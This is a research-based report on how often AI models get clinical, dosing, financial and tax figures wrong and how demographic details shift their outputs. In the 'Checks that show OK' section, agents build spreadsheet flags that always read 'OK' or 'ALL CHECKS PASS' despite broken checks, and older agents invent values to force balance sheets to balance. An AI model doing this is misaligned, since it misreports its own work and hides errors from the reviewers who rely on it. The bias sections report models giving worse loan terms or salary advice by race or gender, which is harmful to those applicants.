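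MedCalc-Bench, a test built to measure numerical errors, contained silent numerical errors itself. Neither the makers' manual review nor a major conference caught them, and other researchers used the test for more than a year before these two audits. Few hospitals check their own calculators as closely as the audits checked the benchmark. An error rate measured against an unchecked answer key is hard to interpret because it mixes the model's mistakes with the key's.

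### Scores on the corrected test

A MedCalc-Bench score can depend more on the version of the benchmark than on the model. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 54.4 percent, but didn't say which version it used. Ye and colleagues ran the same model on two versions and got 62.6 percent on the original and 80.5 percent on a revision from November 2025. They concluded that Anthropic had probably used the original. The revision replaced about 70 percent of the test cases and annotations, so label errors alone don't explain the 18-point difference.

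More recent systems do somewhat better on the verified test, which has 1,100 questions, 20 for each calculator. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached 86.7 percent in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. In their system, GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each calculator in advance, a specially trained Qwen3-8B extracted the values from each note, and the program did the calculation. They also cite a score of 86.2 percent that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote and ran its own code.

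| System | Version of the test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one worked example | Original | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with code | Original | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with code | November 2025 revision | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with code | Verified | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.5 programs, Qwen3-8B extraction | Verified | 86.7% |

The last two scores are too close to rank the systems, which both get about one answer in seven wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the strongest models from their makers, so the best systems of late 2026 can probably do better. Models also do much better when given the correct formula.

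Zhong and colleagues sorted the 146 wrong answers in their study by cause. In 80 of them, the model had extracted at least one value incorrectly. In the other 66, the values were right but there was an error in the program, the rounding, the handling of dates or the format of the answer. Not all of these would mislead a doctor, since a date in the wrong format is easy to recognise. The extraction model got 97.5 percent of individual values right, but a calculator needs about six values on average, and one wrong value can make the result wrong.

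Models made mistakes least often with physical measurements and laboratory tests, where the note usually states the value outright. They made more extraction errors with scores for risk, diagnosis and severity because these depend on judgement about symptoms, timing and medical history.

One program converted steroid doses. In one case, a patient was taking 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone by mouth, and the program had to calculate the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, a stronger steroid. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", which contains that word, so it treated the drug as cortisone. Cortisone is weaker than hydrocortisone, so the program returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.029 mg, a dose that is about a fifth too low but looks reasonable. Zhong and colleagues had tested each program on eight randomly chosen examples, which may not cover every drug. The program would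 make the same mistake for every patient on oral hydrocortisone, whereas a model that makes an arithmetic error may get the next patient right.

Even the reference label in this case is slightly off. By the usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone equals 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a ratio of 0.0375, which gives 6.11 mg. The label of 6.029 mg matches a ratio truncated to 0.037. The difference is within the 5 percent tolerance, so it does not affect the grading. Krohn-Grimberghe lists rounding in the steroid calculator among the faults he found.

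In another case, the note described a 47-year-old man with chest pain who had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. His reference HEART score was 5, which included high cholesterol as a third risk factor because he took atorvastatin. The extraction model didn't infer high cholesterol, so the program returned 4. It's debatable whether this was a mistake, because doctors often prescribe statins to people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol. The lower score would also have made little difference to his care, since 4 and 5 are both in the middle risk band.

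### How the test differs from a hospital

MedCalc-Bench makes the task easier than it is in practice. According to *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), existing tests typically ask for one calculation at a time and often specify the calculator. A doctor is more likely to ask a general question about a patient, which may require several calculators or using one calculator's result as an input to another. *MedCalc-Pro* adds such questions. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) also tests more realistic situations and separately grades the choice of calculator, the gathering of evidence and the precision of the result. A model can extract every value correctly and still return a misleading number if it uses the wrong calculator.

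Finding the right value is also harder in a real chart. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* describes a test in which models combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as an insurance claim reviewer would. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 43.9 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7 percent. These figures are not rates of numerical error, because the test isn't about calculation and a model can fail it by leaving something out. But they suggest that even the newest models have trouble with records like these, where last year's creatinine may be a few pages from this morning's.

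### Doses

Wrong doses can harm patients more directly than wrong scores, but there is much less evidence on how often models give them.

In an early comparison, two of three models outscored nurses on pediatric dosing. In mid-2024, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues gave nine questions to the models and to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards (*Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, 2025). ChatGPT-4o and a version of Claude 3 answered all nine correctly, the nurses averaged 93 percent, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got 67 percent. Levin and colleagues describe all of Llama's mistakes as "reduction errors", which seems to mean that the doses were too low.

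The questions tested little besides arithmetic and units. In one, a doctor orders 10 mg/kg of dipyrone, a painkiller, for a 10 kg child, and the bottle contains 1.25 g per 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and the liquid contains 250 mg per ml, so the answer is 0.4 ml. Nobody had to find the weight in a chart or decide whether the drug was suitable.

Nine questions are also too few to show that a model is safe. A model that gets one such question in four wrong would still have about an 8 percent chance of answering all nine correctly. The nurses' result is probably more useful today, because it shows that experienced people got about one answer in fifteen wrong on simple dose calculations.

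Doctors now also ask AI tools what dose to give, which requires the right medical source as well as correct arithmetic. OpenEvidence is a medical search tool that answers such questions from published research, and its company claims that almost two thirds of US physicians actively use it. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues in which the tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. It also made a factual rather than numerical error when it summarised research that didn't apply to a question about managing a miscarriage.

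WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), from an association of health librarians in Wisconsin, describes this study as a literature review combined with a set of specific drug queries. The study shows that a widely used tool can recommend a dangerous dose, but it can't provide an error rate. So many physicians use the tool that even one dangerous recommendation in ten thousand questions could matter.

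*Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a test released in October 2026 by Doximity, which sells AI tools to doctors and health systems. Doximity found many dose errors in general-purpose models and said its own dose-checking tool did better. The company has an obvious interest in that result. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes how it competes with other AI firms largely on clinical reliability and has launched a product called DoseCheck. More than 190 health systems have bought its AI products, up from 165 a quarter earlier.

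Doximity's test may be accurate, but the company chose the questions, and a developer knows which questions its own product handles well. The ranking is therefore harder to accept than the finding that general models sometimes give dangerous doses. A few clear examples can establish that finding, but the ranking depends on a fair choice of questions and competitors.

Broader comparisons of medical AI don't settle how often clinical calculations and doses are wrong. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In one part of the study, the general models did better on 100 physicians' questions, which covered medications among other topics, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

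NOHARM, a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers, came to the opposite conclusion, at least as Doximity presents it. The study tested how often AI recommendations could harm patients in 1,100 scenarios. Doximity reports that specialised medical systems consistently did better than general ones, with its own product ahead of OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The two studies tested different models on different questions, so both could be right. They graded whole answers for correctness or safety and did not measure dose errors separately.

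Tests that do isolate doses can be too simple. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on dosing by language models, concerns potassium, which hospitals give routinely even though a small dosing error can cause a fatal heart rhythm. It points out that MedAgentBench, an existing test of AI agents, asks the agent to apply only one rule for dosing potassium. A real order also has to account for things like the patient's kidney function and other drugs. An agent that always applies the rule correctly would pass the test but could still give too much potassium to someone whose kidneys can't remove it.

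### Misleading numbers and actual harm

The public also gets clinical numbers from AI, usually with no professional to check them. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests.

A normal range can mislead even when it is copied correctly from a good source, because it depends on the laboratory and often on the patient's age and sex. One of the case reports in MedCalc-Bench gives a normal range of 9 to 52 units per litre for ALT, a liver enzyme. A result of 45 would look normal against that range, but it would be a reason for another test if the patient's own laboratory had an upper limit of 40. In this report's terms, using the wrong range is closest to an extraction error, because the range is real but belongs to a different laboratory or group of patients.

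A person with liver disease could see a normal-looking number and not go back to the doctor. Showing actual harm would require finding a patient who relied on the range, delayed treatment and got worse as a result. Such cases are hard to find, because a reassured patient has no reason to report anything, and a doctor who later finds advanced disease may never learn what the patient had read.

The studies of doses and scores used test questions and published cases, so their wrong answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. The excessive dose from OpenEvidence would injure a patient only if a doctor ordered it and neither the pharmacist nor the nurse caught it. How often that happens depends on the clinicians as much as on the model, and physicians sometimes follow wrong advice from AI.

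## How often are financial figures wrong?

Published error rates for financial work range from about 1 percent to more than 60 percent, even for strong models. Much of the difference comes from whether a test grades each figure separately or grades a whole memo, spreadsheet or tax return and fails it if a single figure is wrong. Lenders and investors usually receive the whole document, so whole-document tests are closer to the risk they run, but these tests are a poor guide to how often any one number is wrong.

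### Investment memos

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, measured both rates on the same documents. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash each write one research memo per company per quarter for 30 large listed companies from 2023 to 2025, 1,440 in total. The models worked only from the company's official filings and releases for that quarter. A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with those documents.

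Between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of each model's claims contradicted the documents. But a typical memo contained 50 or 60 claims, so between 37 and 41 percent of the memos had at least one contradicted claim. Most of the 1,063 contradicted claims were numerical errors, with 774 giving a wrong value and 155 a wrong growth rate. In the other 134, almost all from GPT-5.5, the model said the company hadn't disclosed a figure when it had.

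The errors also came in clusters. If GPT-5.5's errors had been spread randomly across its memos, about 68 percent of the memos would have contained at least one. Only 37 percent did, but those memos had three errors each on average, and 25 of them had six or more. An analyst who finds one mistake in a memo has good reason to look for others.

A GPT-5.5 memo on the retailer Home Depot lists growth in comparable sales as not disclosed, although the earnings release gives it as 0.8 percent. The memo also gives quarterly sales of $39.7 billion for the whole company and $52.8 billion for one division, Building Materials, which is impossible. The division's figure is almost certainly for the full year, a period error. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, but anyone who compares the two will see the problem.

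The rate of 1 to 2 percent is probably somewhat too low. Human reviewers agreed with 94 percent of a sample of 200 contradictions the program found, so few were false alarms. But the paper doesn't show how often the program passed a wrong claim, because it has blank placeholders where the results of that audit should be. The program also couldn't resolve 5 to 11 percent of the claims.

### Looking up a figure and calculating with it

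The memos mostly required models to copy figures and work out simple changes. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested harder calculations on 24 spreadsheets about private equity funds, with invented figures in layouts taken from eight real files. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and four versions of Gemini (2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro). The study tested GPT-5.2 and Claude both with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

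Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.4 percent of about 500 questions correctly, the highest score. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.7 to 80.4 percent and Claude's from 66.7 to 80.2 percent. Together, the three best configurations got 93.6 percent of simple lookups right, 76.2 percent of questions that required a sum, average or maximum, and 33.3 percent of those that asked for the median ratio of debt to earnings. Rounding can't explain the drop, since grading generally accepted numbers within 5 percent of the reference answer.

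These models had no calculator and couldn't run code, so a current system with tools would do much better on medians. But tools wouldn't fix every error. The models received each spreadsheet as plain text, without the borders and colours that often mark where one fund ends and the next begins. On counting questions, such as how many companies each fund held, the three best configurations were right only two thirds of the time. Ravnik and colleagues think the missing formatting is the likely reason.

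The largest file, with 152 companies in eight funds, was the hardest. The models' average accuracy on it was 48.6 percent, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82 percent. A due diligence team (investors checking a fund before they buy into it) may have to read hundreds of such files a year.

### Building a spreadsheet from scratch

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes MBABench-2.0, the most demanding test of current models. Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks, such as valuing a company, scheduling its debts or planning its budget. Each task supplies a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions. An agent (a language model and the software it works through) has to build a financial model and use it to answer the questions. The hardest task would take a person with at least three years' experience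 about 33 hours.

More than 20 agents each attempted the tasks once. Each agent paired one of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, with a chat product, a coding tool, an Excel add-in or a program the researchers had written.

The top agents solved most of the easy tasks. On tasks of medium difficulty and above, the best agent got 59 percent of the workbooks numerically right. On the hard tasks alone it got 45 percent right, or nine of only 20, so two more successes would have raised the figure to 55 percent.

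A workbook counted as numerically right only if every answer in it was right. One task has 130 questions. If an agent answered each one correctly 99.6 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 130 right only 59 percent of the time. The share of wrong figures is therefore probably far below the 41 percent of workbooks that failed. But the errors aren't independent, because a single wrong assumption can make many answers wrong at once.

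The benchmark's pass rate is much lower, at 16 percent for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. To pass, a workbook must have every answer right and meet nearly all of more than a hundred other criteria. These cover its layout, how easily an auditor can follow the formulas, and whether it still works when the inputs change. Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Cowork app was the only agent to answer every question correctly on the task with 130 questions, but it failed because it had fixed the dates and the ten-year horizon in the formulas and the workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially.

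The same model's pass rate could also change a lot between commercial products while its numerical accuracy stayed about the same. So 84 percent of the best agent's workbooks fell short of a professional standard, but many of those contained no wrong answer.

### Comparison with human experts

MBABench-2.0 has no human baseline. Poeltl and colleagues argue that a human score would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. They are right, but without a baseline we can't tell whether 59 percent is worse than an ordinary analyst would do alone.

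An earlier study, *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), compared finance professionals with AI agents building the same financial models from scratch. Experts graded ten tasks against a detailed scoring guide. The professionals averaged 77.2 percent of the available points, GPT-5.4 70.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8 percent. The study also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only a language model graded those two, and it gave higher scores than the experts when both graded the same work.

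People's lead over GPT-5.4 isn't firmly established, because GPT-5.4 beat the human on three of the ten tasks and almost half of its total deficit came from one bad forecast, for the technology company Rackspace. The gap for Opus 4.6 is larger and more consistent. The graders judged that six of its ten financial models would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the humans'. The agents were much faster, taking about an hour per task compared with 18 hours for the people.

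Financial models also lost points for weak assumptions or poor structure, so these scores are not error rates. The experts tended to lose points on judgement, for example by assuming a constant growth rate without a reason, which a reviewer can see and challenge. The agents sometimes placed invented values among correct ones, which a reviewer can find only by checking the cells.

Two of the ten tasks were lending models, for the cruise line Carnival and the casino company MGM. The experts averaged 78 percent on them, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67 percent for Opus 4.6. Two tasks are far too few to estimate how often language models get credit analysis wrong.

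### Why stronger agents still misread

Poeltl and colleagues examined every MBABench-2.0 workbook with a wrong or missing answer and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Simple interest where the task specified the Canadian compound method |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Gross profit including other income, compared with a budget figure that excluded it |
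| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Every answer cell left blank |
| Implementation error | 11% | 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | A product's share of customers growing past 100 percent |

Delivery failures are mostly visible, because the answers are blank or show an error code. The last example in the table should be visible too, since it made a market look about 50 times too large. Most of the other failures would be silent. In one definition error, seven agents gave the balance of a company's share capital (933.6 million) when the question asked how much cash had flowed in or out through it (26.4 million). Both are real figures for the same company.

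Among the twelve stronger agents, which ran Claude and GPT, misreading and poor judgement caused 85 percent of the failures, and errors in building or delivering the workbook caused 13 percent. Among the weaker agents, which ran Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen, the shares were 52 and 47 percent. The stronger agents failed on fewer tasks overall, but Poeltl and colleagues found that they made no fewer errors of reading and judgement. This comparison may undercount such errors by the weaker agents, because a workbook with blank answers can't show whether the agent understood the question.

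This is probably because errors in building a spreadsheet leave visible signs. A broken formula shows #NAME?, and a balance sheet with a missing entry doesn't balance, so a capable agent can detect the fault and repair it. If the agent has misread the instructions, the spreadsheet can still calculate and balance. Only a comparison with the instructions would reveal the error, and the agent has already misread them.

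Errors of judgement are even harder to detect, because they break unwritten rules. Some agents repaid a company's debts only from its cash and never used a credit line that its bank had committed. A finance professional would assume that the company draws on the credit line when cash runs short, even if the instructions don't mention it.

One of the study's examples is a misreading that can look reasonable. Suppose a company has a cost of $100 a day and the task requires monthly figures based on the daily ones. The cost is $3,100 for January, which has 31 days, and $2,800 for February, which has 28. An agent that takes a shortcut divides the yearly cost of $36,500 by 12 and enters $3,041.67 for every month. February is then almost 9 percent too high, but the twelve months still add up to $36,500, so a reviewer who checked only the annual total would not find the error.

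The same task includes costs that average $100 per calendar day but occur only on weekdays. The weekly total should be $700, or $140 per weekday. An agent that records $100 per weekday gets only $500 a week, so in this case the annual total is wrong too.

### Checks that show "OK"

Professional spreadsheets usually contain checks, such as a cell that tests whether the balance sheet balances, and a master flag on the first page that summarises them. Nearly every agent in MBABench-2.0 added both. But in dozens of workbooks, the flag showed "OK" while some checks were broken.

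A workbook by Grok 4.6 shows how this happens. Its master flag covered 24 checks with the formula IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL"), which displays "OK" if no cell says FAIL. A check that can't run shows #VALUE! instead of FAIL, so the formula doesn't count it. If all 24 checks broke, the flag would still show "OK". Counting the checks that passed and requiring all 24 would be safer.

Other flags could never show a warning. When working in Excel, Claude Opus 5 often typed the flag as plain text or coloured it permanently green. One of its workbooks showed "ALL CHECKS PASS" on the summary page while the debt payment schedule contained #NAME? errors. A false all-clear is probably worse than no flag, because a busy reviewer may skip the parts it marks as correct.

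Some checks run correctly but cannot find errors. GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is always true of an average. Few agents compared their results with outside figures, such as the profit margins of similar companies. Such a comparison might expose a misreading.

Krumdick and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem in the older agents' work. When a balance sheet didn't balance, the agents often made up implausible values to make it balance. For example, if assets are $500 million and liabilities and equity total $480 million, an agent should look for the cause of the $20 million difference. Adding $20 million of "other liabilities" makes the sheet balance but removes the evidence of the original error.

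### Questions about existing workbooks

Many people in finance spend more time reading other people's spreadsheets than building new ones. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested language models on this kind of reading with 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each about one workbook or data file. On the launch leaderboard of 30 September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3 percent of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1 percent. The median pass rate of the 20 model configurations was 19.3 percent.

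Each professional started from a workflow in which AI models had already failed, so these scores don't mean that models get most workplace questions about spreadsheets wrong. Suppose a finance team sends a model 1,000 requests and it gets 900 right. The model would score near zero on a test made only from the other 100. Newer models would score higher, and so would the same model if some of its failures were due to chance, but the scores would still be far below 90 percent.

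The grading lowers the scores further because an answer had to meet all of its criteria. There were 11 per answer on average, and many had nothing to do with numbers.

Only six of the 70 tasks are about finance and investing, so the benchmark can't provide an error rate for the field, but it illustrates a kind of error that other tests tend to miss. One finance task was to identify tenants who had a rent discount about to end or a chance to leave their lease early. Muse Spark 1.3 found the six tenants with discounts but left out three who qualified only because they could leave. Those three were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them. All six tenants it listed were correct, but using the list to add up the rent at risk would give a total that was too low.

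### Tax returns

Tax returns are a good test of silent errors because every line has a correct answer and tax authorities expect all of them to be right. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) introduced a set of test returns and two ways of grading them. Strict grading requires every line to match exactly, while lenient grading allows a difference of up to $5 per line. The paper first tested two Gemini 2.5 models and two Claude 4 models.

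In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) gave newer models returns for the 2025 tax year. The table shows how many returns were right on every line.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported |

The gain from search suggests that many of the mistakes were formula errors, because search lets a model look up the current rules. Some of the mistakes were small, so the $5 allowance raised GPT-6's scores to 54 percent without search and 78 percent with it.

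Without search, GPT-6 got 83 percent of individual lines right but only 38 percent of whole tax returns. Lines on a tax form depend on one another, in chains of up to 30 steps, so an early mistake carries into the later lines that depend on it. GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in the longer chains.

Han and colleagues also had models translate the forms into a program, tested it line by line on sample returns and had the models repair the lines that failed. GPT-6's program then got every test return right. But a fault in a program affects every case of the same kind, as with the steroid calculator that mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone. GPT-5.5's program for the 2024 tax year got 91 percent of lines right but only 35 percent of returns, mainly because of a mistake in line 35a, which calculates the refund. Everyone who was owed a refund got the wrong amount.

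The reference labels weren't perfect either. The researchers compared 50 of the formulas that Claude Opus 5.5 had written with those in the reference program, and seven gave different results for some taxpayers. Six of the differences were Claude's mistakes. The seventh came from an error in the reference program, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

### How one wrong figure spreads

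Most figures in a financial model are inputs to other calculations, so one error can change many results. In a model that tracks a company's daily cash balance for ten years, if an agent omits a $100 expense on the first day, the balance is wrong on all 3,653 days.

Errors also grow when a later step multiplies them. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year, but a language model overlooks $1 million of annual rent and reports $11 million. A buyer paying eight times earnings would then pay $88 million instead of $80 million, and a bank lending up to four times earnings would offer $44 million instead of $40 million.

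Valuations are especially sensitive to the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future money to reflect delay and risk. A common formula for a company whose cash flow grows steadily is:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A company with a cash flow of $100 million and growth of 3 percent is worth 100 ÷ 0.06, or about $1,667 million, at a discount rate of 9 percent. At 8 percent, it is worth 100 ÷ 0.05, or $2,000 million. A mistake of one percentage point in the discount rate adds $333 million, and both rates are ordinary. Krumdick and colleagues warn that an error of this size can move a valuation by hundreds of millions of dollars.

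A missed step can be just as hard to notice. In one MBABench-2.0 task, Excel's standard present value function values the company as of 31 December 2026, but the task requires its value on 20 July 2027, 201 days later. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a value of $500 million in December becomes about $527 million by July. An agent that skips this adjustment reports a figure 5 percent too low, and two competent analysts might easily differ by more than that.

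The cost of an error in a tax filing can depend on a threshold. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) estimates what wrong answers would cost if people filed them, using the US penalty for a substantial understatement, which is 20 percent of the amount underpaid. For an individual or household, the penalty applies if the return understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct amount, whichever is larger. Someone who owes $40,000 and reports $33,000 would pay a $1,400 penalty on top of the missing $7,000. If they reported $35,500, they would owe the missing $4,500 but not this penalty. A taxpayer who overstates the tax faces no penalty but pays too much and may never find out.

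None of these tests followed a wrong figure into a real purchase, loan or tax return, so they can't show how much money such errors cost. Poeltl and colleagues recount a human error from long before banks used language models. When Barclays bought assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, a junior associate's mistake with an unclear spreadsheet led it to buy 179 more assets than it had intended, and Barclays still completed the purchase.

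## When do the numbers change with facts that should not matter?

If a model sometimes misreads a digit at random, some borrowers get a rate that is slightly too high and others get one that is slightly too low, and over many answers the errors roughly cancel. Bias doesn't cancel, because it pushes a group's numbers in one direction.

Suppose a bank has a model suggest a mortgage rate four times for each of two files that are identical except for the applicant's name.

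| Applicant | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Olsen | 6.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Latoya Washington | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The differences within each row are random. If the difference between the two averages persists over many more runs, it is bias. On a $300,000 loan over 30 years, that difference costs Washington about $20 a month, or $7,100 in total. A loan officer who reviews only her file can't see this difference, because Olsen also got 6.6 percent in one run.

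### The paired test

To detect this kind of bias, researchers use a *paired test*. They change one detail in a file, keep everything else the same, and compare the model's two answers. This is hard to do with people, because a loan officer may remember a file they have already judged. A model can judge each version without any memory of the other. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) point out in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that if a model always gives the same output for the same input, the changed detail must have caused any difference between the answers. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that the test can't show why the model responded to the detail.

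An answer can change for reasons other than bias. Creatinine clearance, for example, should change with the patient's sex, because the Cockcroft-Gault formula has a factor for it. Answers can also change at random. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9 to 43.8 percent of answers, depending on the model. Some of those answers might have changed if the researchers had run the same case twice. A shift in one direction is better evidence of bias than a large number of changes.

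### Mortgages

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, judge 1,000 real US mortgage applications six times each, once for every combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. The approval gap grew to 13.3 percentage points for applicants with low scores. The researchers saw similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

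Lenders are not allowed to use race in credit decisions, so an underwriting system would rarely receive it directly, but a name or address can hint at it. 2026 slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues report that when names were the only signal, the racial gap shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest. The model had to choose among rates half a point apart, so an average gap of 0.10 would result if one applicant in five got the next rate up and the rest saw no change.

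More recent models may lean slightly the other way. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models score applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The applicants had the same finances but differed in race, gender, age, citizenship and education. On average, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones, and women scored 0.53 points higher than men. Most of the models followed this pattern, but Claude Sonnet 5 gave Black applicants lower scores.

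White men without a degree had the lowest average score, 75.9, and Black women with a degree had the highest, 78.8. The gap is small, but a bank with a cut-off of 77 would reject an application that scored 75.9 and approve one that scored 78.8. The test used only one set of finances, with a credit score of 680 and no recent missed payments, so it can't show how the models treat weaker applicants, for whom Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps.

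Two studies of small open models reached opposite results, partly with the same model. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real loan applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with many minority residents. Each model saw every application twice, once with its original neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 percent of applications from Hispanic areas of New York with the original neighbourhood and 34.0 percent with the mostly white one. Two other models had smaller gaps, and Mistral 7B had almost none.

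Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, varied only the applicant's name in 1,500 pairs of invented applications. They found no racial gap in the decisions of Gemma 3 12B, and they replicated their core findings in Llama 3.1 8B. The results most likely differ from those in *Hidden in the Reasons* because the prompts in that study gave the percentage of minority residents as a number, which is a stronger signal than a name. Bowen and colleagues also found a much smaller gap with names than with stated race. A lender that tests a model with names alone could therefore miss a bias that appears once the file includes neighbourhood data.

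Tripathy and Buckmann also found that Gemma's internal activity still differed between applicants with Black and white names. Amplifying this difference reversed nearly all of the model's decisions in some conditions. They then had another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and some versions produced a significant bias against Black applicants without an explicit instruction to discriminate. So a model that passes a paired test with one prompt may fail with another.

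Telling a model to avoid bias has had mixed results. Bowen and colleagues added an instruction to "use no bias", which eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut its interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Agarwal and colleagues tried three anti-bias instructions on their small models, but these didn't consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. A lender would have to test any such instruction with its own model and files.

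### Salary advice

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 what salary a job applicant in Denver should request. The applicant mentioned one personal fact, such as being female or a refugee, and the researchers collected 30 answers for each combination of person, field and seniority. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and they mostly suggested lower salaries to refugees.

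The researchers then combined the traits with the highest averages into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The first, a male Asian expatriate, got significantly higher figures than the second, a female Hispanic refugee, in 35 of 40 comparisons. Because these profiles are extremes, the result is weak evidence about a typical user. But an assistant with a memory could gather several such facts over months of conversation and use them in its advice without the user mentioning them again.

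These models are now obsolete. The newer models Chupilkin tested gave slightly higher ratings to women and Black applicants for a management job. Because these were hiring scores, someone would have to repeat the salary test on newer models to find out whether the salary bias has also gone.

### Triage and treatment

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.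 The study used test cases and measured recommendations rather than calculated numbers. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes hospital pilots as a later step.

In 2026, researchers repeated part of this test on OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, with 100 cases and 20 labels. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports that the tool's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across groups, but its advice on mental health screening still varied sharply. Stereotypes may have less influence on triage, tests and treatment because clinical guidelines specify many of those decisions.

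Hospital triage also assigns each patient a number for urgency, with 1 as the most urgent level. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* compared the average level that older models gave to the same patients under different demographic labels. Among men, Claude 3 Sonnet gave an average of 2.71 to Black patients and 3.10 to Asian patients. This gap of 0.39 levels means many patients would have moved by a whole level. For o3-mini, the two averages were 2.88 and 2.85.

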